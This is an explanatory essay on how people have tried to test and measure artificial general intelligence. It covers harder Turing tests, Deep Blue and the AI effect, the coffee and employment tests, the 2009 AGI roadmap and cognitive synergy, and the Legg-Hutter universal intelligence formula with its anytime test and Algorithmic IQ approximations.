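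Harder versions of the test may still separate people from machines. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argued that no computer could pass a rigorous test without having experienced the world as people do. He proposed asking questions that draw on associations people form without noticing, such as how well an invented word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. Jones and Bergen's results are some evidence against his argument, because asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because the models were trained on so much text about them. But few of their interrogators were as systematic as French proposed.

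Other studies have found machines easier to catch. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put several people and several AI systems into group discussions, where the human judges were right 72% of the time. It had only 17 human participants, and the machines' messages were more than three times as long as the people's, which probably gave them away. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes ten earlier games in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 nine times, and recommends longer conversations with voice and video. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study that ran 72,191 tests across six tasks, including word association and estimating colours, and found that the gap between people and machines had narrowed but not closed.

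Demands for a longer test predate 2025. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules require each of three judges to interview every candidate for two hours, so passing a 15-minute test does not settle the bet. Both men agreed to the terms long before anyone knew which side they would favour.

### Chess and the wrong inference from people

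Chess is a simpler case because nobody disputes that the machine won. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It could not play draughts or hold a conversation.

Many people had expected a machine that excelled at chess to be capable of more than chess. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess.

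Their inference was sensible when applied to people. A person can't examine 200 million positions a second, so a strong human player has to rely on judgement, planning and memory, which are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue's speed let it do without most of these. The same score therefore indicated different abilities in a person and a machine, and construct validity established on people didn't carry over. Any human test used on machines has this weakness, including the examinations companies now use to advertise their models.

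After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thinking to flying without flapping one's wings. Some people see this as an honest correction, and others see it as a perfect example of the AI effect.

### Moved goalposts or a bad test?

Gonçalves defines the AI effect as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once they succeed. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Turing made a similar observation in 1948, when he wrote that two people might disagree about whether an object was intelligent because one of them had found out the rules of its behaviour.

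If the complaint is right, critics will reject any system and no test can produce consensus, but if the tests were bad, better ones might produce it. Several kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases.

Objections are easiest to check when they are dated, because one made before a machine passed the test can't have been invented to avoid conceding. By this criterion, both chess and the Turing test look like bad tests. Gonçalves reports that Turing had been content with chess as a first test until critics dismissed it in 1949 because it follows fixed rules. That was 48 years before Deep Blue won. Block published his lookup-table argument against the Turing test in 1981, and Hayes and Ford made their own argument against it in 1995.

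But this criterion is too generous to critics on its own. According to Jones and Bergen, people have made more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about the Turing test, so somebody is bound to have anticipated any objection that a critic finds convenient. Checking what the same person said before the result is more informative. Hofstadter fails this check for chess, as he more or less admitted, while Hayes and Ford pass it for the Turing test.

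The system's other abilities are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's sincerity. If chess had required general intelligence, Deep Blue should have been good at other things, and it wasn't. Language models are a harder case. GPT-4.5 could do many things besides imitate a student, so the narrow-solution reading fits it less neatly than it fits Deep Blue or Eugene Goostman. But its score in the game didn't track those abilities, so a pass was little evidence of what else the model could do.

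Gonçalves asks who, before language models, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. The question is a good challenge to anyone who now calls fluent conversation trivial. It has less force against someone who accepts that the models do something intelligent and denies only that a five-minute imitation shows general ability.

It also matters whether a critic would apply the new standard to people. Almost everyone would fail a test of general intelligence that required proving original theorems. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, said in 1949 that a machine must write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. He never changed this standard, but no behaviour could show that a machine had met it. Turing replied that by such a standard we couldn't be sure that other people think.

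Critics can protect themselves from the charge of changing their criteria by naming in advance what would change their minds, as Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did with a list of ten tasks. Developers could likewise state before a test what else a passing system should be able to do.

### Coffee and a university degree

Two older proposals would test a machine in ordinary life to avoid the weaknesses of chess and conversation as tests. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a robot should enter an unfamiliar American home and work out how to make a cup of coffee, which means finding the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug. A 2009 roadmap for AGI research used this as a milestone. Ben Goertzel proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and earn a degree.

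As of late 2026, no system appears to have a recognised pass on either test. AGI Society included both in its September survey of proposed tests and noted that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed. Astra is software, so it could attempt the coffee test only by controlling a robot.

Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. By the end of 2025, robots had shown much of what the test requires, but in separate demonstrations. One model from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens in homes that were not in its training data, and another made espresso for hours on a professional machine it had practised with.

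The student test is hard to judge because Goertzel didn't specify which parts of student life were essential. In 2024 researchers at the Swiss university EPFL found that GPT-4 correctly answered about two thirds of the questions they took from 50 of the university's courses, and models have improved greatly since. But answering questions is only part of what Goertzel asked for, since a student also attends laboratory classes, works in groups and builds on last year's material. A degree earned entirely online would satisfy some readers of his proposal and not others.

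A narrow system could also pass either test. A company could train a robot on coffee-making in 10,000 kitchens and end up with one that makes excellent coffee but can't make toast. People can raise this objection before anyone builds such a robot. Outsiders could choose the homes, ban remote operators, and require the robot to do a few unannounced chores after serving the coffee.

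## Why did the first shared roadmap not become a common measure?

In the late 2000s, a small group of researchers tried to agree on a series of milestones between the AI of the day and a human adult. They adopted Wozniak's coffee test as one of them. The group produced a roadmap, but nobody has found a way to measure progress with it.

### Nilsson's employment test

The roadmap's end point came from Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers. In 2005 he suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His sample, which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces, includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper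 and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. In reply, he asked what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

This clearly measured progress better than the Turing test, because it gives a number long before anyone reaches the goal. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from a research institute concerned with AI risk, leaned towards it as a working definition. MIRI noted that Nilsson went on to require only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers had automated them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI also doubted that any one person could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations, so the test requires more than one human can do.

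Nilsson's fraction depends on how one counts jobs. Geographer and retail salesperson are one entry each, so automating either would raise the score by the same amount, even though there are thousands of times as many salespeople. The fraction also doesn't show whether one system does the jobs or many separate programs do, although Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems". If 300 programs each did one of 1,500 jobs, the score would be 20%, the same as if a single system had learned all 300.

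Some people would also reject the goal itself. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's criterion in an essay about the Turing Trap, his term for an equilibrium in which people without power cannot improve their outcomes. Someone who shares that worry could accept the employment test as a description of human-level AI but not want it to guide research.

### Three workshops

Goertzel wrote in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (September 2008) that it was "not so hard" to tell when someone had achieved human-level AGI, but much subtler to judge incremental progress. He proposed a series of preschool tests for robots and virtual characters.

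A month later the AI researchers John Laird and Pat Langley held the first of two workshops on evaluation, in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The participants discussed the difficulty of measuring generality and the more basic problem of telling when anyone had made progress. According to Laird and colleagues, this was difficult because researchers rarely compared their systems and had no shared tests. None of the major projects used the Turing test, and comparing whole designs by experiment was still infeasible. The participants deliberately did not propose a test and left that to later meetings, the next of which took place in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2009.

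Rohrer, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, described the field's awkward position in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*. When outsiders asked AGI researchers what they were trying to do and how they would know when they had done it, the researchers had to answer collectively that they didn't yet know. He warned that researchers might favour benchmarks on which their own systems would do well. He thought full consensus might be too ambitious and recommended choosing several benchmarks that were useful to many people. He also wanted a benchmark to give meaningful scores to both primitive and advanced systems.

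The roadmap began at a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009, which Goertzel organised with the engineer Itamar Arel. They hoped to agree on a path to human-level AGI and on milestones for measuring progress. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account, says the main obstacle was that nobody knew how intelligence works, including which parts were essential and whether there were a few powerful principles or "a huge kludge of random techniques". The group therefore started with tasks that they thought a general intelligence could do and no hand-coded narrow program could. The same participant proposed the coffee test, arguing that building a robot with general learning skills was the only economical way to pass it.

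### A map based on child development

Adams, Arel and ten colleagues published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). A technology roadmap usually runs from a known starting point to a desired result, and they acknowledged that they initially had neither a well-defined start nor an agreed target. They considered a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI "practically impossible" because human intelligence is so varied. The most they could agree on was Nilsson's goal of a system that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. They chose human infancy as the starting point.

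Between these ends they drew a grid. The vertical axis shows what an individual can do, in terms of the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of childhood. In the first two years, a child learns to perceive and move. From two to six, the child can picture things and use language but can't yet organise ideas consistently. From six to adolescence, the child learns basic logic and arithmetic. After that, the child learns to reason about hypothetical cases.

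The horizontal axis shows engagement with other people and their culture, using ideas from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. It begins with internalisation, in which speaking aloud gradually turns into silent thought. Next comes the "zone of proximal development", which is what a learner can do with help but not alone. Last are the tools a culture hands down, such as books and calculators. This axis is harder to justify than the vertical one, because Piaget's stages come in order, while Vygotsky's ideas describe aspects of learning that don't form a sequence. An adult taking up the violin, for example, can also do some things only with a teacher's help.

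The researchers then placed scenarios on the grid, each combining some tasks with a setting. Adams and colleagues describe six in detail, and Nilsson's employment test is the seventh. The last column of the table follows the interpretation of the map in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019).

| Scenario | What the system has to do | Level of development |
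|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games from picture, sound and score, including games its developers have never seen | All levels |
| Preschool learning | Play, talk and build things in a real or virtual preschool | Lower middle |
| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a story as a film sequence, or a film in words | Lower middle to high |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass its assessments | Middle to high |
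| School learning | Study in a real high-school class, represented by an avatar on a screen | Middle to high, with more use of tools |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | High, but short of full human level |
| Employment test | Learn to do the jobs people do for pay | Highest |

A researcher would turn a scenario into a test by choosing one of 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning or social interaction, and writing a task for it. In one preschool example, Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. This tests whether it can model another person's beliefs. In the coffee test, the robot has to respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door.

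Adams and colleagues refused to put the competences in order. Some researchers wanted to start with perception and movement, and others with language and logic, so any fixed order would have favoured one camp. They declined to design a competition for a similar reason. They also let researchers skip the parts of a scenario that fell outside their own work. In the high-school scenario, hidden human staff could do the system's seeing and listening for it. These choices kept everyone involved, but the resulting roadmap had milestones with no set route between them.

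The roadmap's closest thing to a scale was a rule of thumb. A system that did well on tasks covering 25% of the competences, in several scenarios, could claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the builders could say they were almost there. But one system could reach 50% by succeeding at perception, movement, memory, attention, learning, motivation and emotion, and another by succeeding at the other seven areas, which include reasoning, planning and communication. The two would have no area in common, and the rule gives no way to decide which is closer to AGI. Adams and colleagues accepted that they had no precise measure of progress, and that somebody could pass a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", meaning a bundle of narrow programs with a simple rule for choosing between them.

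Basing the map on children caused a further problem, because machines don't find things difficult in the same order as people. The coffee test sits near the top of the map, yet Adams and colleagues thought most ten-year-olds could do it with a little practice, and a ten-year-old is only in Piaget's third stage. A chart in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) shows AI's progress as a human age, which appears to fall over time, from a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005 and a ten-year-old child at an unknown future date. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that human tests can mislead when machines take them, a pitfall that chess also exposed. Language models passed examinations meant for adult professionals before any robot was known to have passed the coffee test.

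### What the roadmap had achieved by 2019

The article by Adams and colleagues ended by asking others to describe the scenarios in more detail and to write the tasks and scoring rules. It has 150 citations in the academic database Scopus, so plenty of researchers noticed the map. But according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who study technology forecasting, it remained a loose set of milestones and the hoped-for roadmap "did not materialize". The 13 workshop participants could agree on very little, even though all of them had been working mainly on human-level AI.

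In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice attribute the problem partly to each participant advocating a roadmap that suited the system he or she was building. Rohrer had feared something similar would happen with benchmarks. The organisers had wanted a road and were disappointed to get something more like a mountain range, where climbers at the bottom can't tell which of many paths is easiest.

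More roadmaps followed, and a field with several roadmaps has no common measure, even if each one is sensible. In 2014 Goertzel and Yu outlined a new one in *From here to AGI*, acknowledging that the complex designs meant to lead to AGI were still only partially implemented and inadequately tested. That year they also proposed a measure of software's general intelligence in *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*. In 2016 another group, led by Tomas Mikolov, described a simulated "kindergarten" in which a scripted teacher would reward a learning program.

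By 2019, AI systems had achieved impressive results in video games, reading and schoolwork, areas that made up more than half of the 2009 map. Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote that researchers had arguably completed up to half of the milestones, and thought the map had been a much better guide to progress than forecasts. They also called the amount of "true progress" debatable.

The results they cite help explain the doubt. One was a DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games, but its developers trained a separate network for each game. Another, AlphaStar, played only StarCraft II. A third, Go-Explore, made its breakthrough on a notoriously hard game partly by returning to saved states of the game, although the roadmap barred access to a game's internal workings. The 2009 scenario required a single system that could learn games its developers had never seen, and none of these was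 such a system. For reading, Gruetzemacher and Paradice cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It took in only text, whereas systems in the roadmap's reading scenario start with picture books. An observer who applied the original conditions would therefore have recorded much less progress than one who counted subject areas.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed a new mapping exercise in which 15 to 20 experts would meet for four half-days. The experts would draw a network of technologies and milestones joined by arrows, and vote with stickers on which to keep. A network would represent the many possible paths better than a single road, and could show where supporters of rival approaches expect to pass the same milestone. Researchers would still need a separate way to decide how far along a path a system had come.

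The video-game scenario now has a more exact successor in *AI GameStore* (2026), which proposes testing machines on representative samples of all the games people have designed or might design. It would compare how well a machine and a typical human learn from the same amount of play. The proposal specifies which games to choose and what to compare the scores with, which the 2009 scenario left open. Its developers describe what they have built so far as "a first, very small step".

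### Why partial progress may be invisible

Goertzel suspected that the problem had a deeper cause than disagreement among researchers. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) offered a possible explanation, which they called "tricky cognitive synergy". They were building OpenCog, an AGI system made up of several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process.

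Cognitive synergy is the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on several components helping one another. In their simplified example, a human-level system needs ten components. With eight, it is badly impaired, and with six, it can hardly do anything. The "tricky" part is their further assumption that, for any given task, somebody can write a narrow program that is much simpler than the six-component system and does the task much better.

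Some invented scores show how this would look to an outsider. Suppose there are ten tasks, each marked out of 100, and the complete system would score 90 on every one. A version with six components scores 5 on each task, and a version with eight scores 25. For each task there is also a narrow program that scores 40 on that task and zero on the rest. Whichever task the outsider tests, the narrow program for it beats the six-component version by 40 to 5 and the eight-component version by 40 to 25. The system overtakes the narrow programs only when it is nearly finished.

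Drawing on their own work, Goertzel and Wigmore argued that a component that has to cooperate with many others must be more flexible than one that works alone, so it takes longer to build. Building such a component makes little sense for someone who wants a good score on one task by next year.

If the hypothesis is right, a developer who has done most of the work towards AGI may have nothing impressive to show. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing compelling intermediate results, since two thirds of an AGI system may be no more useful than two thirds of a brain. Scores would also give little early warning of AGI, because they would stay low for most of the project and then rise steeply near the end.

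In an email discussion that Goertzel added below the post, Russell Wallace suggested a compound test made up of many different tasks. Averaged over all ten tasks, the invented scores now put the six components ahead, with 5 against 4 for each narrow program. A developer could still bundle the ten narrow programs together and score 40, which is the "big switch statement" again. But bundling gets harder as the list of tasks grows. Ten narrow programs might be simpler than six flexible components, but ten thousand probably would not be, and no bundle would contain a program for an unannounced task. Tricky synergy is therefore a good argument against short, fixed tests and a weaker one against large tests that keep changing. Goertzel replied that the ranking of systems would still depend on how testers weighted the tasks. This is true, but it is a separate problem from partial systems having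 no measurable progress.

Another commenter, Richard Loosemore, wanted to see a system's developmental history. A coffee-making robot would interest him only if it could also show how it had learned the skills that led up to making coffee. Goertzel objected that a developer could program the finished skill and then reveal it in stages. An evaluator with the training logs might well catch this.

### Testing the argument on brains and language models

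The comparison with two thirds of a brain supports the argument less well than it seems to. Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost the ability to form new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. Hendrycks and colleagues list this ability among their ten core abilities, yet Molaison's general intelligence and command of language survived. Other functions fit Goertzel and Wigmore's description better. A commenter who worked in neuropsychological assessment wrote that planning relies on several processes working together, so it is hard to tell from a patient's poor planning which one has failed.

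Language models are a better test of the argument because they have come closest to generality since 2011. Their early history partly fits it. In 2019 GPT-2 scored 55 on a benchmark of conversational reading comprehension on which people scored about 89. A system trained specifically on that benchmark was already close to the human score, so anyone judging by that result would have favoured the narrow system.

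The later history does not fit the ten-component example. GPT-3 was visibly more capable than GPT-2 in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 was beating most specialised systems on the standard benchmarks that OpenAI reported. Few experts called GPT-4 a general intelligence, and it had obvious gaps in memory and planning. A partial system had overtaken narrow programs on many tasks well before there was any agreement that it was general, which could not happen in that example.

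A likely reason is that developers did not build language models one faculty at a time. GPT-2 had much the same design as GPT-3 on a smaller scale, so it was already a complete working system, though a weak one. A mouse, similarly, survives with small-scale versions of perception, memory, learning and movement. Goertzel and Wigmore's argument applies to a project that adds components one by one and works properly only when the last is in place. It gives less reason to expect hidden progress in a project that enlarges a weak but complete system.

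Defenders of the argument can reply that language models are the wrong approach to AGI. Goertzel argued in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that incremental improvement of such models was not a viable way to reach human-level AGI, and he may still be right that they need further components. But if only systems that take the right approach count as evidence about partial progress, and only a theory of AGI can identify that approach, no result from another kind of system could ever count against the theory.

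### The risk of excusing a lack of results

Goertzel and Wigmore expected readers to suspect them of making excuses. They wrote that they would love to have a rigorous way to test their progress, not least to persuade sceptics and funders, and that they would celebrate if anyone found one. They also admitted that they had proved nothing. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but a project making no progress could make the same argument.

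Even if the argument is correct, a lack of results doesn't count in a project's favour. Suppose a funder thinks 5% of AGI projects are on a workable path. If neither good nor bad projects have results at the halfway point, the funder should still give a project without results a 5% chance of being on a workable path. That estimate should fall once some of the good projects ought to have finished. If half of the good projects would succeed within ten years and the bad ones never would, the estimate for a project that hasn't succeeded after ten years should be about 2.6%.

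If the hypothesis is right, each new component will help more than the one before. A builder could therefore name the next component in advance and say how much scores should rise across many tasks, rather than just ask for patience. In the invented example, a rise from 5 to 25 on all ten tasks would be evidence for the builder's theory, even though the system would still trail every narrow program. Goertzel and Wigmore expected a future science of AGI to include formal theorems about these effects. Goertzel's later *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) restated synergy in terms of category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and presented this as a hopeful step towards such theorems.

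Researchers can also start with a capable system and remove parts. Laird and colleagues listed adding, removing and changing components among the standard ways to study a human-level system. If synergy is as strong as in the ten-component example, removing an important component should cripple the system on nearly every task. Removing the adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is a rough version of this experiment. It lowered the model's score by more than a third but did not cripple it.

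## Can general intelligence be measured with a formula?

The 2009 roadmap described a fine-grained measure of AGI as practically impossible, but Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their equation was meant to score anything that acts and learns, from a fly to a superintelligent machine. Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of an ideal agent. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so later researchers built tests that approximate it. These tests can rank simple learning programs sensibly, but they have revealed little about people or near-AGI systems.

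### Scoring an agent in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. In each round, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing. The agent then chooses its next action.

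In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter argue that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this pattern of actions, observations and rewards.

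Their formula adds up an agent's results across all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Σ adds up the results.

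The set is infinite, so the environments can't all have the same weight. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simple ones. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length usually has no short description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

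Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence, so they want a measure that rewards it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

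The formula gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that just records which actions have led to reward would rank higher. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

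People would also get a score under the formula, but their performance would not define the scale. This was attractive because tests designed for humans had proved unreliable for machines. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), simple programs had scored about as well as people on IQ tests in 2003. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would beat some learning algorithms on their measure. A single scale would also let developers measure an unfinished system's progress, which a pass-or-fail test does not.

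No computer can calculate K in general. To know that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. The formula also requires results from infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever.

Legg and Hutter knew this and presented the formula as a definition, leaving practical tests for later. They compared it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, but defining randomness by a fixed list of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to prove something about a particular system, since any real test would cover only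 a finite sample.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the programming language. Sorting a list takes one command in some languages and many lines in others. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore relative to a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, and the formula doesn't specify which machine to use.

Suppose there are only two environments. The first rewards an agent for pressing a different button from last time, and the second rewards it for pressing the same one. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 2 and 3 bits long, so the environments have weights of 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns a total reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while agent B earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A scores 1/4 and B scores 1/8, so A ranks higher. On another machine, these lengths are swapped.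 B now scores 1/4 and A scores 1/8, although neither agent has changed.

Changing the reference machine has a limited effect on an environment's complexity, because any reference machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator program. If the translator is 20 bits long, switching machines adds at most 20 bits to the complexity of any environment. This is negligible for an environment whose program is a million bits long. But 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and the simplest environments, whose complexity changes most in relative terms, dominate the score.

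Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change how agents ranked. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Hutter helped to show that the problem could be serious.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight and divide the rest among all the others. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first move is right and below 0.001 if it is wrong, regardless of its other abilities. AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, gets almost the lowest possible score if its first move is wrong.

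A second construction can give any computable strategy, even doing nothing, close to the highest possible score. The reference machine assigns most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen strategy, but never rewards it again once it deviates. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would rule out these contrived ones. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, by looking for a stable probability distribution over them, but found that no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and the limit on translator length would have to be strict. The rigged machine in Leike and Hutter's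 second construction needs only ten extra bits to run ordinary programs, yet it can keep AIXI following a bad strategy until the expected reward drops to 1/1,000.

Legg and Veness (2011) gave two other replies in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The first is that a very powerful agent would do well on any reference machine if it could first practise on sample environments. This may answer the objection for AIXI, but they accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents, which include any near-AGI system. Their second reply is that a simple, ordinary machine might work well enough in practice, and they tested this by experiment.

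Leike and Hutter's result shows that the formula can't settle a dispute by itself. If two companies had near-AGI systems with different strengths, each could look for a reference machine that favoured its own system. The result concerns the worst case, though, so it doesn't show that an ordinary reference machine would give absurd rankings.

### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a practical test for people, animals and machines of any speed. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

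They argued that a tester couldn't simply draw a random sample of environments using Legg and Hutter's weights. The 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, so the sample would consist mostly of trivial puzzles. An agent that solved those and failed at everything else could outscore one that did reasonably well at every level of complexity.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made three main changes to the environments:

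- They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that a computer can calculate. It combines the length of the program with the longest time it takes to respond, over a limited number of rounds.
- They required that the agent's actions can always affect its rewards within a set number of moves, which rules out heaven and hell.
- They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and used only environments in which random behaviour averages zero. Otherwise, a fast agent could collect points by pressing buttons at random.

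In one of the simplest examples, an agent faces a row of black and white cups. Each button the agent can press changes the colour of one cup, and the environment changes another after every move. The agent gains a point whenever all the cups are white and loses one whenever they are all black.

The test starts at the lowest level of complexity and gives the agent one microsecond in the first environment. Each new environment lasts 50% longer than the one before, so after about 35 of them the time reaches a second, which is long enough that a person could begin to respond. The level of complexity depends on the agent's results. If an agent averages 0.4 in an environment at level 10, the next one is at level 12, and if it averages −0.4, the next one is at level 8. The final score is the average reward across all the environments. An agent that fails on purpose to get easier environments gains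 little, because the negative rewards count towards its score.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a higher level of complexity does not guarantee a harder task. An environment may be complex only because it contains an elaborate puzzle that appears after one particular sequence of 20 moves. An agent pressing two buttons at random would find that sequence about once in a million attempts. In all the others, it would encounter only the simple part of the environment.

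Researchers on the anYnt project (short for "Anytime Universal Intelligence") developed an intelligence test called Λone. In *The ANYNT project intelligence test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues criticised existing tests for people and animals because they lacked a mathematical foundation, could not be applied to every kind of system, or both. The project's researchers then compared people with learning programs in simplified environments that had only three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than basic Q-learning, a standard algorithm that continually updates its estimate of each action's value in each situation.

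*On the universality of cognitive tests (2013)* took the project's results as a sign that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". Legg and Veness suspected that the prototype's environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Both explanations are plausible, but they assume that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. The formula was supposed to measure intelligence without using humans as the standard, yet researchers used that standard to decide whether the test worked. It is hard to see what else they could have done, since a test that ranked people level with a basic algorithm would persuade hardly anyone.

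### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their measure, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (Algorithmic IQ), avoids calculating complexity by generating programs at random, one bit at a time, as if by tossing a coin. A particular 10-bit program has a 1/1,024 chance of being generated, which is the weight it should have. A plain average of the agent's rewards across the sampled programs therefore already includes the weights.

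Legg and Veness's reference machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols. In each round, the program receives the agent's recent actions and outputs a series of symbols. The first becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second becomes the observation. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, which avoids waiting forever for programs that never stop but also excludes environments that are just slow. They run each remaining program twice, once with the signs of the rewards flipped, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

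They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order:

1. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI
2. a version of Q-learning that adjusts its own learning rate
3. a more advanced version of ordinary Q-learning
4. basic Q-learning
5. an agent that usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations
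6. an agent that acts at random

MC-AIXI did comparatively worse in shorter trials, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving it more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

Legg and Veness tested how much the reference machine mattered by varying the number of symbols from 2 to 20, swapping the order of the reward and observation, and raising the time limit. The results were broadly the same. This is encouraging, but these were small changes to one machine, and they admitted that a single machine gave them only "one data point". All six agents were simple enough for the researchers to predict their ranking. The experiment shows that the formula can produce a workable test for basic learning programs, but not that the test could separate two near-AGI systems.

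### Why no formula became the standard

In its September 2026 survey, AGI Society listed the anytime test as one proposal among many. None of these measures became standard, partly for practical reasons. Rohrer wrote that a benchmark nobody could compute would have no practical value, however good it was otherwise. The later tests can run on a computer, but each depends on its designers' choice of programming language, time limit and which environments to exclude. A score on the anytime test is therefore not comparable with an Algorithmic IQ, and there are now several scales instead of the single one Legg and Hutter promised.

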